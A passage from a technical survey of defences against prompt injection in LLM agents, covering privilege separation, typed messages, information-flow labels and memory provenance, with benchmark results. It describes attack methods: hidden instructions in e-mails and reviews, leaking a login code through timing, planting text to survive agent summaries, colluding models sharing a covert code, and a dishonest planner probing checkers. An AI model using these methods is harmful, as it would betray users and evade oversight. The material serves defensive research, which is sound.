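*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) addresses false values directly. Its system, PFI, has a trusted agent with full access to the user's tools and an untrusted agent with very little. As in Willison's design, software replaces each piece of untrusted data with a name, such as `#DATA0`, before the result reaches the trusted agent. When the trusted agent needs something from the data, it sends the untrusted agent a query that specifies the form of the answer, such as a date and a location. The answers come back as new names. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the untrusted agent may have some harmless tools, such as web search or a shell confined to public files.

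PFI alerts the user in two situations. The first is when the trusted agent puts untrusted data into its final answer or into an action that the untrusted agent could not take itself, such as sending an e-mail. The second is when the trusted agent needs to follow instructions found in the data. For example, if a user asks the agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, the agent must take its next commands from the guide. A fake guide could then lead the agent to install malware, even if it contains no text addressed to the agent. PFI shows the user the guide and its source, and passes the text to the trusted agent only if the user approves.

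The researchers tested PFI with four models on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks involving messages, files, travel and banking, and the other benchmark has 19 tasks on an operating system's command line, adapted from AgentBench. They added attacks that rely on false information alone, and wrote by hand the rules on which data and tools to trust. Against an undefended agent, attacks succeeded on 39 to 81 percent of AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, and on at least 94 percent of the command-line tasks. None succeeded against PFI. On average, PFI raised the share of tasks completed without a successful attack from 27.8 to 55.7 percent on AgentDojo and from 2.6 to 67.8 percent on the command line.

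The zero depends on Kim and colleagues counting an attack as failed whenever PFI alerts the user, since the user may then refuse. The alerts don't protect a user who approves without reading. PFI raised an average of 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task and 1.05 per command-line task, compared with 4.11 and 1.84 for a system that requests approval for every tool call. PFI took 63 percent longer than the undefended agent on AgentDojo and more than three times as long on the command-line tasks.

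### Choosing where to cut

The best place to cut depends mainly on whether someone could write down the steps before reading any untrusted data. Costa and colleagues make this distinction exact. Let D be the set of all states that the data might be in. For each state d, let S(d) be the set of action sequences, each ending in a reply to the user, that complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to S(d) for every d in D:

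⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

A task is data-independent if an agent can complete it with the same tool calls whatever data it reads, and data-dependent otherwise. For this definition to fit designs that use variables, a call that passes on a variable has to count as the same call whatever the variable contains. Sending today's schedule to John is then data-independent, because the same calls work for any calendar. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, because the entries determine which tools the agent needs. Costa and colleagues conclude that a planner that can only pass variables along, without learning anything about their contents, can complete only data-independent tasks.

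Tests made up mostly of data-independent tasks make fixed plans look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, covering shopping, software projects and daily errands. CaMeL, which fixes a program in advance, completed none of them with any of four models, while the same models without a defence completed between 10 and 60 percent. They had told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which may have removed one way around the problem.

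The same difficulty arises in fixing software bugs. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that a planner often cannot list every error it might meet while debugging. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 232 bug-fixing tasks in which the bug report might be hostile. An undefended agent fixed 61.2 percent of the bugs, but prepared attacks succeeded in 97 percent of cases. When the researchers withheld the report from the privileged agent and blocked all messages to it from the agent that read the report, the privileged agent fixed none of the bugs.

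In a variant of the design, the agent that had read the report could send hints of up to 100 characters, which an attack detector screened. The privileged agent now fixed 62.5 percent of the bugs, at about twice the cost of the undefended agent. No prepared attack succeeded, but attacks designed for this system succeeded in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7 percent. Hints therefore restore the lost ability to fix bugs, but the design no longer guarantees that attacks will fail.

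These results suggest a rule for choosing:

1. If the request settles every step, fix the steps before any model reads untrusted text. Use an action selector if no model needs to read the results, and map-reduce if the same question applies to many separate documents. For other tasks, use a program with quarantined models.
2. If the next step depends on the text in a few foreseeable ways, write a branch for each and let the quarantined model return only the choice. Assume that an attacker makes this choice, and include only branches whose results would then be acceptable.
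3. If nobody can list the steps in advance, separate out any part of the task that can have a fixed plan. For the rest, require approval for serious actions, or run the agent where it cannot take them.

"If this e-mail is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" falls under the second case. The worst result is an unwanted calendar entry, which most users would accept. "If this e-mail is an invoice, pay it" has the same structure, but automatic payment is never acceptable. According to *Adaptive Evaluation*, the deepest open problem for these defences is that designers have no principled way to tell which tasks of this kind they can secure. It also warns that asking the user gives the attacker a chance to deceive them, and that frequent requests wear users down.

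### The planner must still be competent and honest

All these divisions protect the plan from hostile data, but they don't protect anyone from a privileged model that plans badly or dishonestly. In the schedule example, a dishonest privileged model could add a recipient of its choosing to the program, and the controller would send the e-mail there. Li, Mallick and colleagues describe the abstract planner as the most trusted part of ACE, and they confine the program it writes mainly because the code may be faulty rather than malicious. Kim and colleagues give PFI's trusted agent full privileges and exclude both model errors and tampering by suppliers from their threat model.

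Separation can also make an honest planner less competent, because it cannot see the data. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that an undefended agent completed and PFI did not. In 76 percent of them, the trusted agent had mishandled the untrusted data, usually by misusing the placeholder names for that data. On the command line, when the untrusted agent could not answer a query, the trusted agent often assumed that a file or permission was missing and kept issuing commands.

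The privileged model may be dishonest or wrong, so the system also needs limits that do not depend on its plan. For example, an e-mail tool that rejects every address outside the company will not send the schedule to an outsider, even if the plan includes an outside address.

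## Restricting the messages between components

A privileged model that sees only the names of variables cannot complete a task whose next step depends on what the variables contain. One remedy is to let the quarantined model answer questions about the contents in a form that cannot carry an instruction. Ordinary programs already restrict messages in this way. The OpenSSH monitor, for example, accepts only the requests in its table. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), which studies attacks that pass between apps in ChatGPT, notes that fixed rules cannot check free text the way they check such requests. Only another language model could judge what the text means, and it would have the same weaknesses as the first.

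Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, therefore ban free text from these answers. The quarantined side may return only four types of value:

- an integer;
- a decimal number;
- a true/false value;
- a choice from a fixed list, which the designer has written and vetted in advance.

A message can combine several of these values, for example in a short list. The quarantined side can also store free text in a variable that the privileged model cannot read, as in Willison's dual-model design. The privileged model may send any message to the quarantined side, because the quarantined side does not choose actions.

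### Three case studies

Jacob and colleagues built undefended and protected versions of three agents. They measured utility without an attack and how often an attack succeeded.

| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, protected | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
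| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent received 500 requests for products in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million items. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. For the attack, they added a fake safety alert to one review of the product the user wanted. The alert contained a claim that the product was illegal and an instruction for the agent to leave the page.

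In the protected version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged agent takes the median of each score across the reviews and notes how many reviews there were.

The median limits what one hostile reviewer can do. Suppose four honest reviews score 7, 8, 8 and 9, and an attacker adds a fifth that scores 0. The mean falls from 8 to 6.4, but the median is still 8. As long as most reviews are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest scores. If three of the five reviews are hostile, the attacker can set the median to any score. Fake reviews are cheap, so the assumption that most reviews are honest is weakest for a new product with few reviews. The experiment did not test this assumption, because only one review of each product was hostile.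 The privileged agent also reads the rest of the product page directly, so a dishonest seller could still put instructions in the description.

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by exchanging e-mails with another person. The researchers simulated 100 pairs of people and put a marker phrase in the description of every calendar event. The hostile recipient asked for the user's whole calendar, and the attack succeeded if the marker appeared in any e-mail from the agent. In the protected version, the quarantined model converts the e-mails into a list of suggested times, each from a fixed set of slots, and stores details such as the location in a variable. The privileged agent compares the times with the calendar and either proposes others or books the meeting. A separate model, isolated from the quarantined one, writes the reply.

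With this design, an outsider's text can still reach the privileged agent through the calendar. The booked event includes the stored details, which the outsider wrote, and the agent may read the event's description while arranging another meeting.

The bug-fixing agent lost far more utility under protection, about a third. It fixed 81 of 180 bugs, compared with 123 for the undefended agent. Its quarantined side reads the bug report and returns little more than a category of bug and a list of places in the code, which cannot explain what the program should have done instead. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of ordinary language in these reports.

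The zeros in the table are weak evidence on their own, because each agent faced only one prepared attack text. The design is stronger evidence, since no free text from the reviews, e-mails or bug reports reaches the model that chooses the next action. The utility figures are harder to generalise, because another task would need its own message format, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing on a separate set of bugs to settle on one for the third agent.

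### How much a message can carry

A message that can take n different values carries at most log₂ n bits. When a message has several independent fields, their bits add up.

| Message | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A true/false value | 2 | 1 bit |
| A choice among eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| Two review scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | About 6.9 bits |
| Ten choices among eight | 1,073,741,824 | 30 bits |
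| An integer of any size | Unlimited | No limit |

These numbers usually matter little when the attacker is an outsider. Prompt injection works because the receiving model follows instructions in the text it reads. An outsider with complete control of the quarantined model can pick any of the billion messages in the fourth row, but the privileged model still sees only ten items from lists that the designer wrote, none of which is an instruction to forward the user's mail.

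The argument is weaker for long lists and very large integers. The list 105, 103, 110, 111, 114, 101 spells "ignore" in ASCII, and a capable model might notice. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent such decoding attacks. Their claim that an integer cannot represent an instruction holds only if the size of integers is also capped, because a large enough integer can encode any text.

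In FIDES, Costa and colleagues decide what an agent may do with an answer based on how much information its type can hold. True/false values hold the least, followed by choices from a fixed list, then free text. A designer can allow a true/false answer from untrusted data to influence an important action, on the grounds that the outsider controls only one bit. Whether that is safe depends on the action, since one bit is enough to approve a payment.

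An outsider can also use the answers to extract private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* assumes that an attacker can make an answer depend on everything in the query, including secrets. Suppose an agent asks a model whether a stranger's e-mail is urgent, and the query also contains the user's six-digit login code. The e-mail includes an instruction to answer "true" only if the first binary digit of the code is 1. If the agent replies to urgent mail immediately, the stranger learns that digit from the timing. A six-digit code holds just under 20 bits, so 20 such e-mails could reveal all of it. Costa and colleagues accept a similar leak in FIDES, through the order in which an agent calls its tools. The simplest protection is to keep private data out of any query that includes a stranger's text.

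### When the sender and receiver share a code

Capacity matters much more if the designer distrusts the models themselves. Two models might share a code because the same supplier tampered with both, or because they are copies of one model with an unwanted aim. A harmless-looking set of scores could then mean "start now", and checking the format would not reveal it.

A small message makes such a code harder to use. If the only message is one true/false value, a signal to misbehave looks the same as an ordinary answer, so the receiver would often misbehave when no signal was intended. With 30 bits, the sender can reserve one of about a billion possible messages as the signal, and that message would almost never occur by chance. But 30 true/false answers carry as much information as one 30-bit message, so a limit has to cover the whole task.

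Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described the general problem of a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. Lampson listed ways the program might do so. It could keep the data until its owner next used the program, write the data to a file, or send it in a message. It could encode the data in the customer's bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, so that another program could detect the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

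Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because the system needs it for another purpose. The effect on the machine's speed is a covert channel, which nobody intended to carry information. A strict format for the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

A typed answer resembles the bill in Lampson's account. The quarantined model needs it to do its job, and a strict format limits what else it can carry. Covert channels remain, because the model can also vary how long it takes to answer or how often it fails. Lampson's full remedy is to let the customer determine everything the program's owner can observe, and to have the operating system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. In a pipeline, the controller could release answers in a fixed order and at fixed times. Lampson recognised that enforcement might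 take a lot of resources, and suggested that customers who can accept some leakage could limit the capacity of covert channels instead, which is less demanding. Few designers whose only concern is text from strangers will need to go this far.

### Well-formed but false values

A type check verifies only the form of a value, so a false value can pass. A hostile review can get a support score of 0, and a recipient can falsely claim to be free at three o'clock on Friday. A thief's account number would also pass, because it is an integer like the real one.

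Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading information from their threat model and list it among the method's limitations. Two of their three tests could not have detected it. The calendar attack counted as successful only if private text leaked, and the bug-fixing attack only if the agent created a particular extra file. A false line number that sent the agent to the wrong part of the program would not have counted.

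Hostile text can also read like routine office procedure. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes one such attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025. An e-mail asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. A quarantined model has no tools, so it could not submit anything, but such text might still persuade it to classify the e-mail as genuine company business.

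Detecting a false value requires information from another source. For example, software can compare an account number with the company's own list of suppliers, or ask the user to confirm it by telephone. Taking the median over reviews works the same way, since it compares one stranger's claim with other people's.

### Reports that gain trust along a chain

False values do more harm when the receiving model gives them too much weight. Anthropic's engineers recommend using sub-agents, which work for a main agent, to isolate untrusted content and return structured facts. They also warn that the main agent may trust a sub-agent's report more than the raw text behind it, because the report came from "us".

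Suppose a stranger writes on a web forum that a supplier has changed its bank account. One agent reads the post and reports that the supplier has a new account. A second agent combines this with other agents' reports in a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to prepare payments. By then the claim looks like an established fact, although no agent has checked it and its only source is the stranger. Typed messages can make this worse, because a field such as `account_changed: true` doesn't record how certain the claim is or where it came from.

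The remedy is to treat a report as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy input to the model that wrote it. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, follows this rule in its experimental version of FIDES. The quarantined model there answers a single query without tools, and the software marks the answer as untrusted, however reasonable it looks. Field names can help too. `sender_claims_new_account` is better than `account_changed` because it shows that the claim came from the sender.

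### Designing the messages

The designer should start from the decision that the privileged model has to make and include in the message only the values needed for that decision. Every number should have a range, and every list a maximum length. Where the possible answers are known in advance, a fixed list of them is better than a number. The fixed list should include a value for failure, which *SPA* recommends that its quarantined model return when the material does not contain the answer. Without a failure value, the quarantined model has to guess, and the privileged model cannot distinguish that guess from an answer found in the material.

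Ordinary code should then check every message, even if the model's supplier promises to enforce the format. Many suppliers offer constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing any text that would break the format. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees that each field has the right type, but Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* notes that the feature does not support limits on the size of numbers. A designer who asks for a score from 0 to 10 could therefore receive 4,000,000. *Provider Comparison*, by dottxt, which has a competing product, reported in February 2026 that Google's Gemini silently ignored any part of a format that it did not support, including limits on the length of text fields.

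If a message fails the check, the controller should reject the whole message and record a failure. It should not ask the privileged model to repair the message, because that model would then read the text the format was meant to exclude. Error messages can also expose the privileged model to this text. For example, when an answer does not fit the format, Anthropic's Java library includes the answer in the error. The controller should send the privileged model a fixed code instead of such errors.

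Finally, each document should go to a fresh quarantined model, with no memory of the others. Lampson required the same of any confined program, because a program that remembers one customer's data can reveal it later. In the shopping agent, this also helps protect the median score from a single hostile review. If one model read all the reviews together, that review could contain an instruction to score them all 0, and the median would be 0 even if every other reviewer was honest.

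## Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control tracks whether a value came from the user or from a stranger, which a fixed message format cannot show. Software attaches labels to each piece of data, works out the labels of anything that a program or model makes from it, and checks the labels against fixed rules before each action. The policy gate, which applies these rules, can then stop a dangerous action without judging what any text means. *SPA* traces the method's two halves to work from the 1970s, by Bell and LaPadula on secrecy and by Biba on integrity.

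### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data. In the simplest scheme, it marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may learn the data. It can mark the data as public or secret, or list the permitted readers, such as {Ana, Ben}.

Labels differ in how restrictive they are. Untrusted is more restrictive than trusted because fewer actions may depend on untrusted data. Secret is more restrictive than public, and removing a reader from a label's list of allowed readers makes the label more restrictive. Some labels can't be ranked against each other, such as the labels on a trusted secret and an untrusted public web page, because one limits who may read the data and the other limits which actions may depend on it.

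When software mixes data, the result takes the join of the labels, written ⊔. This is the least restrictive label that still respects every restriction on the parts:

- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- public ⊔ secret = secret
- {Ana, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ana, Ben, Dev} = {Ana, Ben}

The third line keeps only the readers who are on both lists, because a person may read the combined data only if they may read every part of it.

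A model's answer may depend on anything in its prompt, and nobody can reliably tell which parts it used. The usual rule is therefore to label the answer with the join of all the labels in the prompt.

### An e-mail summary for the manager

Costa and colleagues introduce FIDES with an example similar to this one. Ana asks her agent to summarise recent e-mails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Ben. The agent finds two e-mails, both addressed to Ana and Ben. One is from Carla, a colleague. The other is from Dev, who works for an outside supplier and has hidden an instruction in it telling the agent to send everything it has read to an unfamiliar address. The software treats each e-mail's sender and recipients as the people permitted to read it.

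| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Carla's e-mail | Trusted | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| Dev's e-mail | Untrusted | Ana, Ben, Dev |
| The summary of both | Untrusted | Ana, Ben |

Costa and colleagues use two basic rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if the decision to make it depends on trusted data alone. The permitted-flow rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. In their tests, the gate lets an agent send an e-mail if either rule allows it.

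| Requested call | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that has read both e-mails sends the summary to Ben | Fails | Passes | Allow |
| The same agent sends the summary to the unfamiliar address | Fails | Fails | Refuse |
| An agent that has seen only variable names sends the summary to Ben | Passes | Passes | Allow |

Now suppose the agent also finds an e-mail about the project that only Ana and the personnel department may read. Only Ana may then read the summary, so sending it to Ben breaks the permitted-flow rule. An agent that has read the e-mails can no longer send it, but one that has seen only variable names still can, because the call follows from Ana's request and the gate treats the disclosure as intentional. But Ana may not have known that the summary would include a confidential e-mail. If such a mistake would be serious, the designer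 should require both rules to pass.

### How FIDES works

FIDES runs a planning loop around the model:

1. The planner, which is ordinary code, adds the latest message to the conversation and sends the conversation to the model.
2. The model replies with a tool call or a final answer. The reply takes the label of the conversation.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the gate compares the labels of the call and its inputs with the rule for that tool. It blocks the call if the check fails.
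4. If the gate allows the call, the software runs the tool. The result takes the join of the labels of the call, its inputs and the data the tool read. The loop then returns to the first step.

In a simple version of this loop, one stranger's e-mail makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent can then do little of importance. FIDES avoids this by comparing the label of each field in a result with the conversation's label. If the field's label would make the conversation more restricted, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model may therefore see an e-mail's date but not its text. Willison's dual-model design, by contrast, hides every result.

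The planner can use a value hidden in a variable in two ways. It can pass the variable to a tool, so a trusted call can carry an untrusted message to a trusted recipient. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the value and specify the format of the answer, which is stored in a new variable. If the planner's next step depends on the answer, it can inspect the new variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label.

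For example, suppose the task is to add any meeting requested in the latest three e-mails to the calendar. The quarantined model first returns true or false for whether the e-mails request a meeting, and the planner's model inspects this answer. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool. The answer's label also records its format, so the calendar tool's rule can accept this one untrusted bit.

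### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that their loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the effect that a particular sequence of tool calls has on stored data, and let d₁ =ₗ d₂ mean that two starting states contain the same public data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

As long as the agent makes the same calls, changing the secrets cannot change the public data. The loop can also enforce safety policies, which forbid specific events that the gate can recognise before they happen, such as a payment influenced by untrusted data.

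The condition "the same calls" still lets an agent leak a secret through its choice of calls. Suppose an agent reads a confidential medical result and books a specialist only if the result is positive. The booking contains no text from the result, but anyone who sees it learns that the result was positive. Explicit secrecy permits this, and it also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages. A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent leaks through the choice of calls, but Costa and colleagues rejected it because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret.

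SPA does track these choices. Its planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs, so a checker can find every condition in it. The checker adds each condition's label to every step in both of its branches, and software blocks any plan that breaks a rule. With GPT-5.4-nano, label checks reduced the share of completed AgentDojo tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. They reduced attack success only from 0.4 percent to zero, because the fixed plan had already stopped nearly every attack. However, the attacks mostly tried to add actions, so the test is a poor measure of how well labels stop false values.

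### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with attack texts that named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to use. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Hiding data helped, but the model could still inspect a variable containing hostile text and obey it. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

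These counts leave out results that the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged. Some were calls that the gate had blocked, and others were attacks that changed only the agent's reply, such as by adding an unearned recommendation for a hotel. FIDES does not try to prevent these reply-only attacks, although a user might care about them.

The next table shows utility without attacks, averaged over AgentDojo's four environments.

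| Model | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 42% | 61% | 50% |
| o1 | 84% | 44% | 78% | 61% |

FIDES recovers part of the utility lost to the checks, and it recovers more with o1, a reasoning model that handles variables better. With o1 and no checks, its utility is only 6.3 percentage points below the ordinary agent's. But the checks stop the attacks, so the relevant loss in utility is the drop from 84 to 61 percent. Many of the tasks that failed with GPT-4o were ones the rules should block, such as reading a bill from a file and paying it.

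Two features of the test limit what it shows about other systems. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a designer facing unknown attackers doesn't have a list of the fields they will use. The researchers also left out the fixed answer formats, which they considered unnecessary for most of the tasks, so the test provides no evidence about that part of the design.

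### CaMeL and its critics

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, adds labels to a fixed plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. It follows the code-then-execute pattern, with a program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike capability tokens, they describe data rather than grant permission for an operation. Before each tool call, a short Python function written for that tool checks the inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

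Suppose the program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it, and sends a message to that address. The interpreter records the channel as the address's source. If the messaging tool accepts only recipients from trusted sources and the channel is untrusted, the interpreter denies the call, even though the program does exactly what the user requested.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list several weaknesses for businesses that want to use it:

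- CaMeL trusts the user's request, which an attacker may have persuaded the user to paste in.
- It does not check what the agent tells the user, so a summary can pass on a hostile instruction.
- The number of times a loop runs, the occurrence of an error or the time a step takes can reveal a secret.
- Two models cost more than one and take longer. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten e-mails could take over ten seconds.
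- A company with hundreds of tools needs hundreds of policy functions, which may become inconsistent.

Proposed defenses include screening requests and replies, limiting loops that depend on secrets, replacing errors with ordinary return values, and padding sensitive steps to a constant duration. To save time, software could reuse plans for common requests and read structured files without a model. Rules could also depend on risk. An agent could read open data after a basic check, but would need a quick confirmation to move a user's own file based on untrusted data, and approval through more than one channel to make a payment.

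Tallam and Miller publish no experiments to support these proposals, and they don't describe the internal tests in which caching and simple parsers cut cost and delay by up to half. Screening is the weakest suggestion because it would partly rely on spotting phrases such as "ignore all previous", and Tallam and Miller call keyword filters brittle in the same paper. The suggestions about loops and errors are more useful because they remove specific leaks, whatever words an attacker uses.

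### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL's policy functions check each call as it happens. They cannot easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed", and they may stop a bad plan only after most of it has run. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to check the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of which steps can follow which, and marks the inputs that come from untrusted sources. A tool called a model checker then tests the rules against every possible path through the diagram. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model and requests a new plan.

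This early check reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 tool policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that are unknown before the program runs, such as who can read a file at that moment, so CaMeL's own checks are still needed. In a test with a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that the researchers had made unsafe, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison illustrates the difference between the systems but doesn't measure it.

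Explaining the violation makes sense if the planner is honest but careless. A dishonest planner could use the explanations to find a harmful plan that breaks no rule. SPA avoids this by rejecting the plan outright, without telling the planner why.

### When everything counts as untrusted

Labels only become more restrictive as data mixes. After enough steps, nearly everything in a long task may count as untrusted and secret, and the gate then blocks most useful actions. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion. CaMeLoT makes it worse because it treats a value as untrusted whenever it cannot determine the value's source in advance.

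One response is to rearrange the agents. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without any real models, using random tasks of up to 20 tool calls. They marked some calls as sensitive and counted how many ended up with a sensitive label. Arrangements in which all messages pass through a central coordinator did worst, because the coordinator picks up the label of everything it forwards and passes it on. Direct links between agents helped, as did using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But someone has to monitor the links, and their number grows from 10 for five agents that can all contact one another to 190 for twenty. Even with the ideal arrangement for each task, many calls inherited sensitive labels, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a safe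 way to relax labels.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) offers a more precise form of separation. A sub-agent reads the untrusted data and returns its answer as a sealed value with a label. The main agent can pass this value on without opening it, so the agent's own label does not change. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, which has no tools, this sub-agent may use some, because the label rules restrict its calls once it has read untrusted data.

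Another approach is to drop labels from inputs that did not affect the answer. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs a model used. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy like that of FIDES still blocked all 34 attack calls. However, it missed a real influence in 3.9 percent of test episodes, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. Costa and colleagues mention a safer variant, in which the software identifies the inputs that mattered and has the model answer again using only those. The omitted inputs cannot directly affect the new answer.

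*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an answer carries about each source. It also suggests that signed documentation from a known maintainer might deserve a less restrictive label than an anonymous web page. However, a signature only identifies the author, who may have copied material from a stranger.

### Asking the user to vouch for data

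A person can also relax a label deliberately. Declassification lets more people read a piece of data, and endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses endorsement to reduce how often an agent interrupts its user.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to information-flow control because researchers tested label-based agents without human help, while ordinary agents in careful use already ask for approval before every consequential action. They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals, and the total number of approvals it needs on the tasks it completes.

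Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. It shows the model the label of its conversation and the rule for each tool, so the model can avoid steps that would block later ones. Before opening a hidden variable, the model must give a reason and list the tool calls it expects to make. It can then open the variable and accept the more restrictive label, or ask the user to endorse the contents. If an e-mail contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the particular call.

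On AgentDojo, the ordinary agent required approval for every consequential tool call. FIDES required approval only when a call broke a rule, and Prudentia also required it when the model requested an endorsement.

| Model | Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with any number | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
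| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly more tasks. With GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks on its own than FIDES did, so the method seems to need a model that can plan with the rules in mind. Prudentia also costs more, averaging 6.3 cents per travel task with GPT-4o, compared with 3.3 cents for FIDES and 1.1 cents for an ordinary agent with label checks.

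Kolluri and colleagues also tested web browsing on the WASP benchmark. Hostile posts diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The legitimate tasks were only to comment on a post or vote for it, which an agent can do without reading untrusted text.

The AgentDojo figures come from runs without attacks and assume that the user would stop any harmful request. That assumption matters more for endorsement than for ordinary approval, because if the user endorses an e-mail without noticing a hostile sentence in it, the agent may carry out a series of actions with no further checks. A system should therefore show the data's source and full text, and reserve endorsement for text short enough for a person to read.

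### Labels on stored memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions. If the software stores a note without its label, a stranger's text can look like the agent's own knowledge days later. In SPA's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, which contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Neither request is suspicious, but the money goes to the attacker unless the account number is still marked as untrusted.

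Secrets also need to keep their labels when an agent stores them. In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent saves a confidential financial forecast and uses it three days later in an operations report. The gate can restrict who receives the report only if the forecast still has its label. Stored text can also affect an agent's choice of tools, as well as the values in a task. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) found that instructions in memory could change this choice in later, unrelated tasks, and that the behaviour could return after someone had corrected it.

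An agent's own summaries are the hardest data to trace. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an attacker who plants pieces of text in several sources and waits for the agent to combine them in a note. A digital signature on the note proves only that the agent wrote it. Ouyang and Hou point out that FIDES does not carry its labels over when the agent combines text this way.

Their system records which earlier entries influenced each new one and how strongly, and it blocks sensitive actions that depend on an entry with a strong link to an outside source. The threshold for a strong link is a weak point. In a simulation where the estimated influence faded with each summary, a threshold of 0.30 was low enough to detect the link after one summary, but detecting it after five required 0.10. An attacker could therefore try to evade the block by passing text through many summaries. Taking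 the join of all the inputs avoids this problem, but it causes more over-labelling.

SPA uses the join. It stores each result with its label and a short description. A later planner receives only the description. If its plan uses the result, the software retrieves the value during execution and restores the original label. In a version of AgentDojo that spreads each task over several requests, later plans retrieved an available result in 89.9 percent of the cases that needed one. However, the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5 to 35.3 percent, mostly because the tasks required the agent to act on outside data.

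Users will sometimes need to make a stored note trusted. In *PerMIT* (2026), the only way to do this is to display the note and have someone or something confirm it. The software then copies exactly the text it displayed into a new, trusted entry and leaves the untrusted original unchanged. This prevents a note from changing after its approval. It also records the decision, which matters because a mistaken confirmation makes hostile text as trusted as the user's own words in every later session.

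## Giving each component only the authority its task needs

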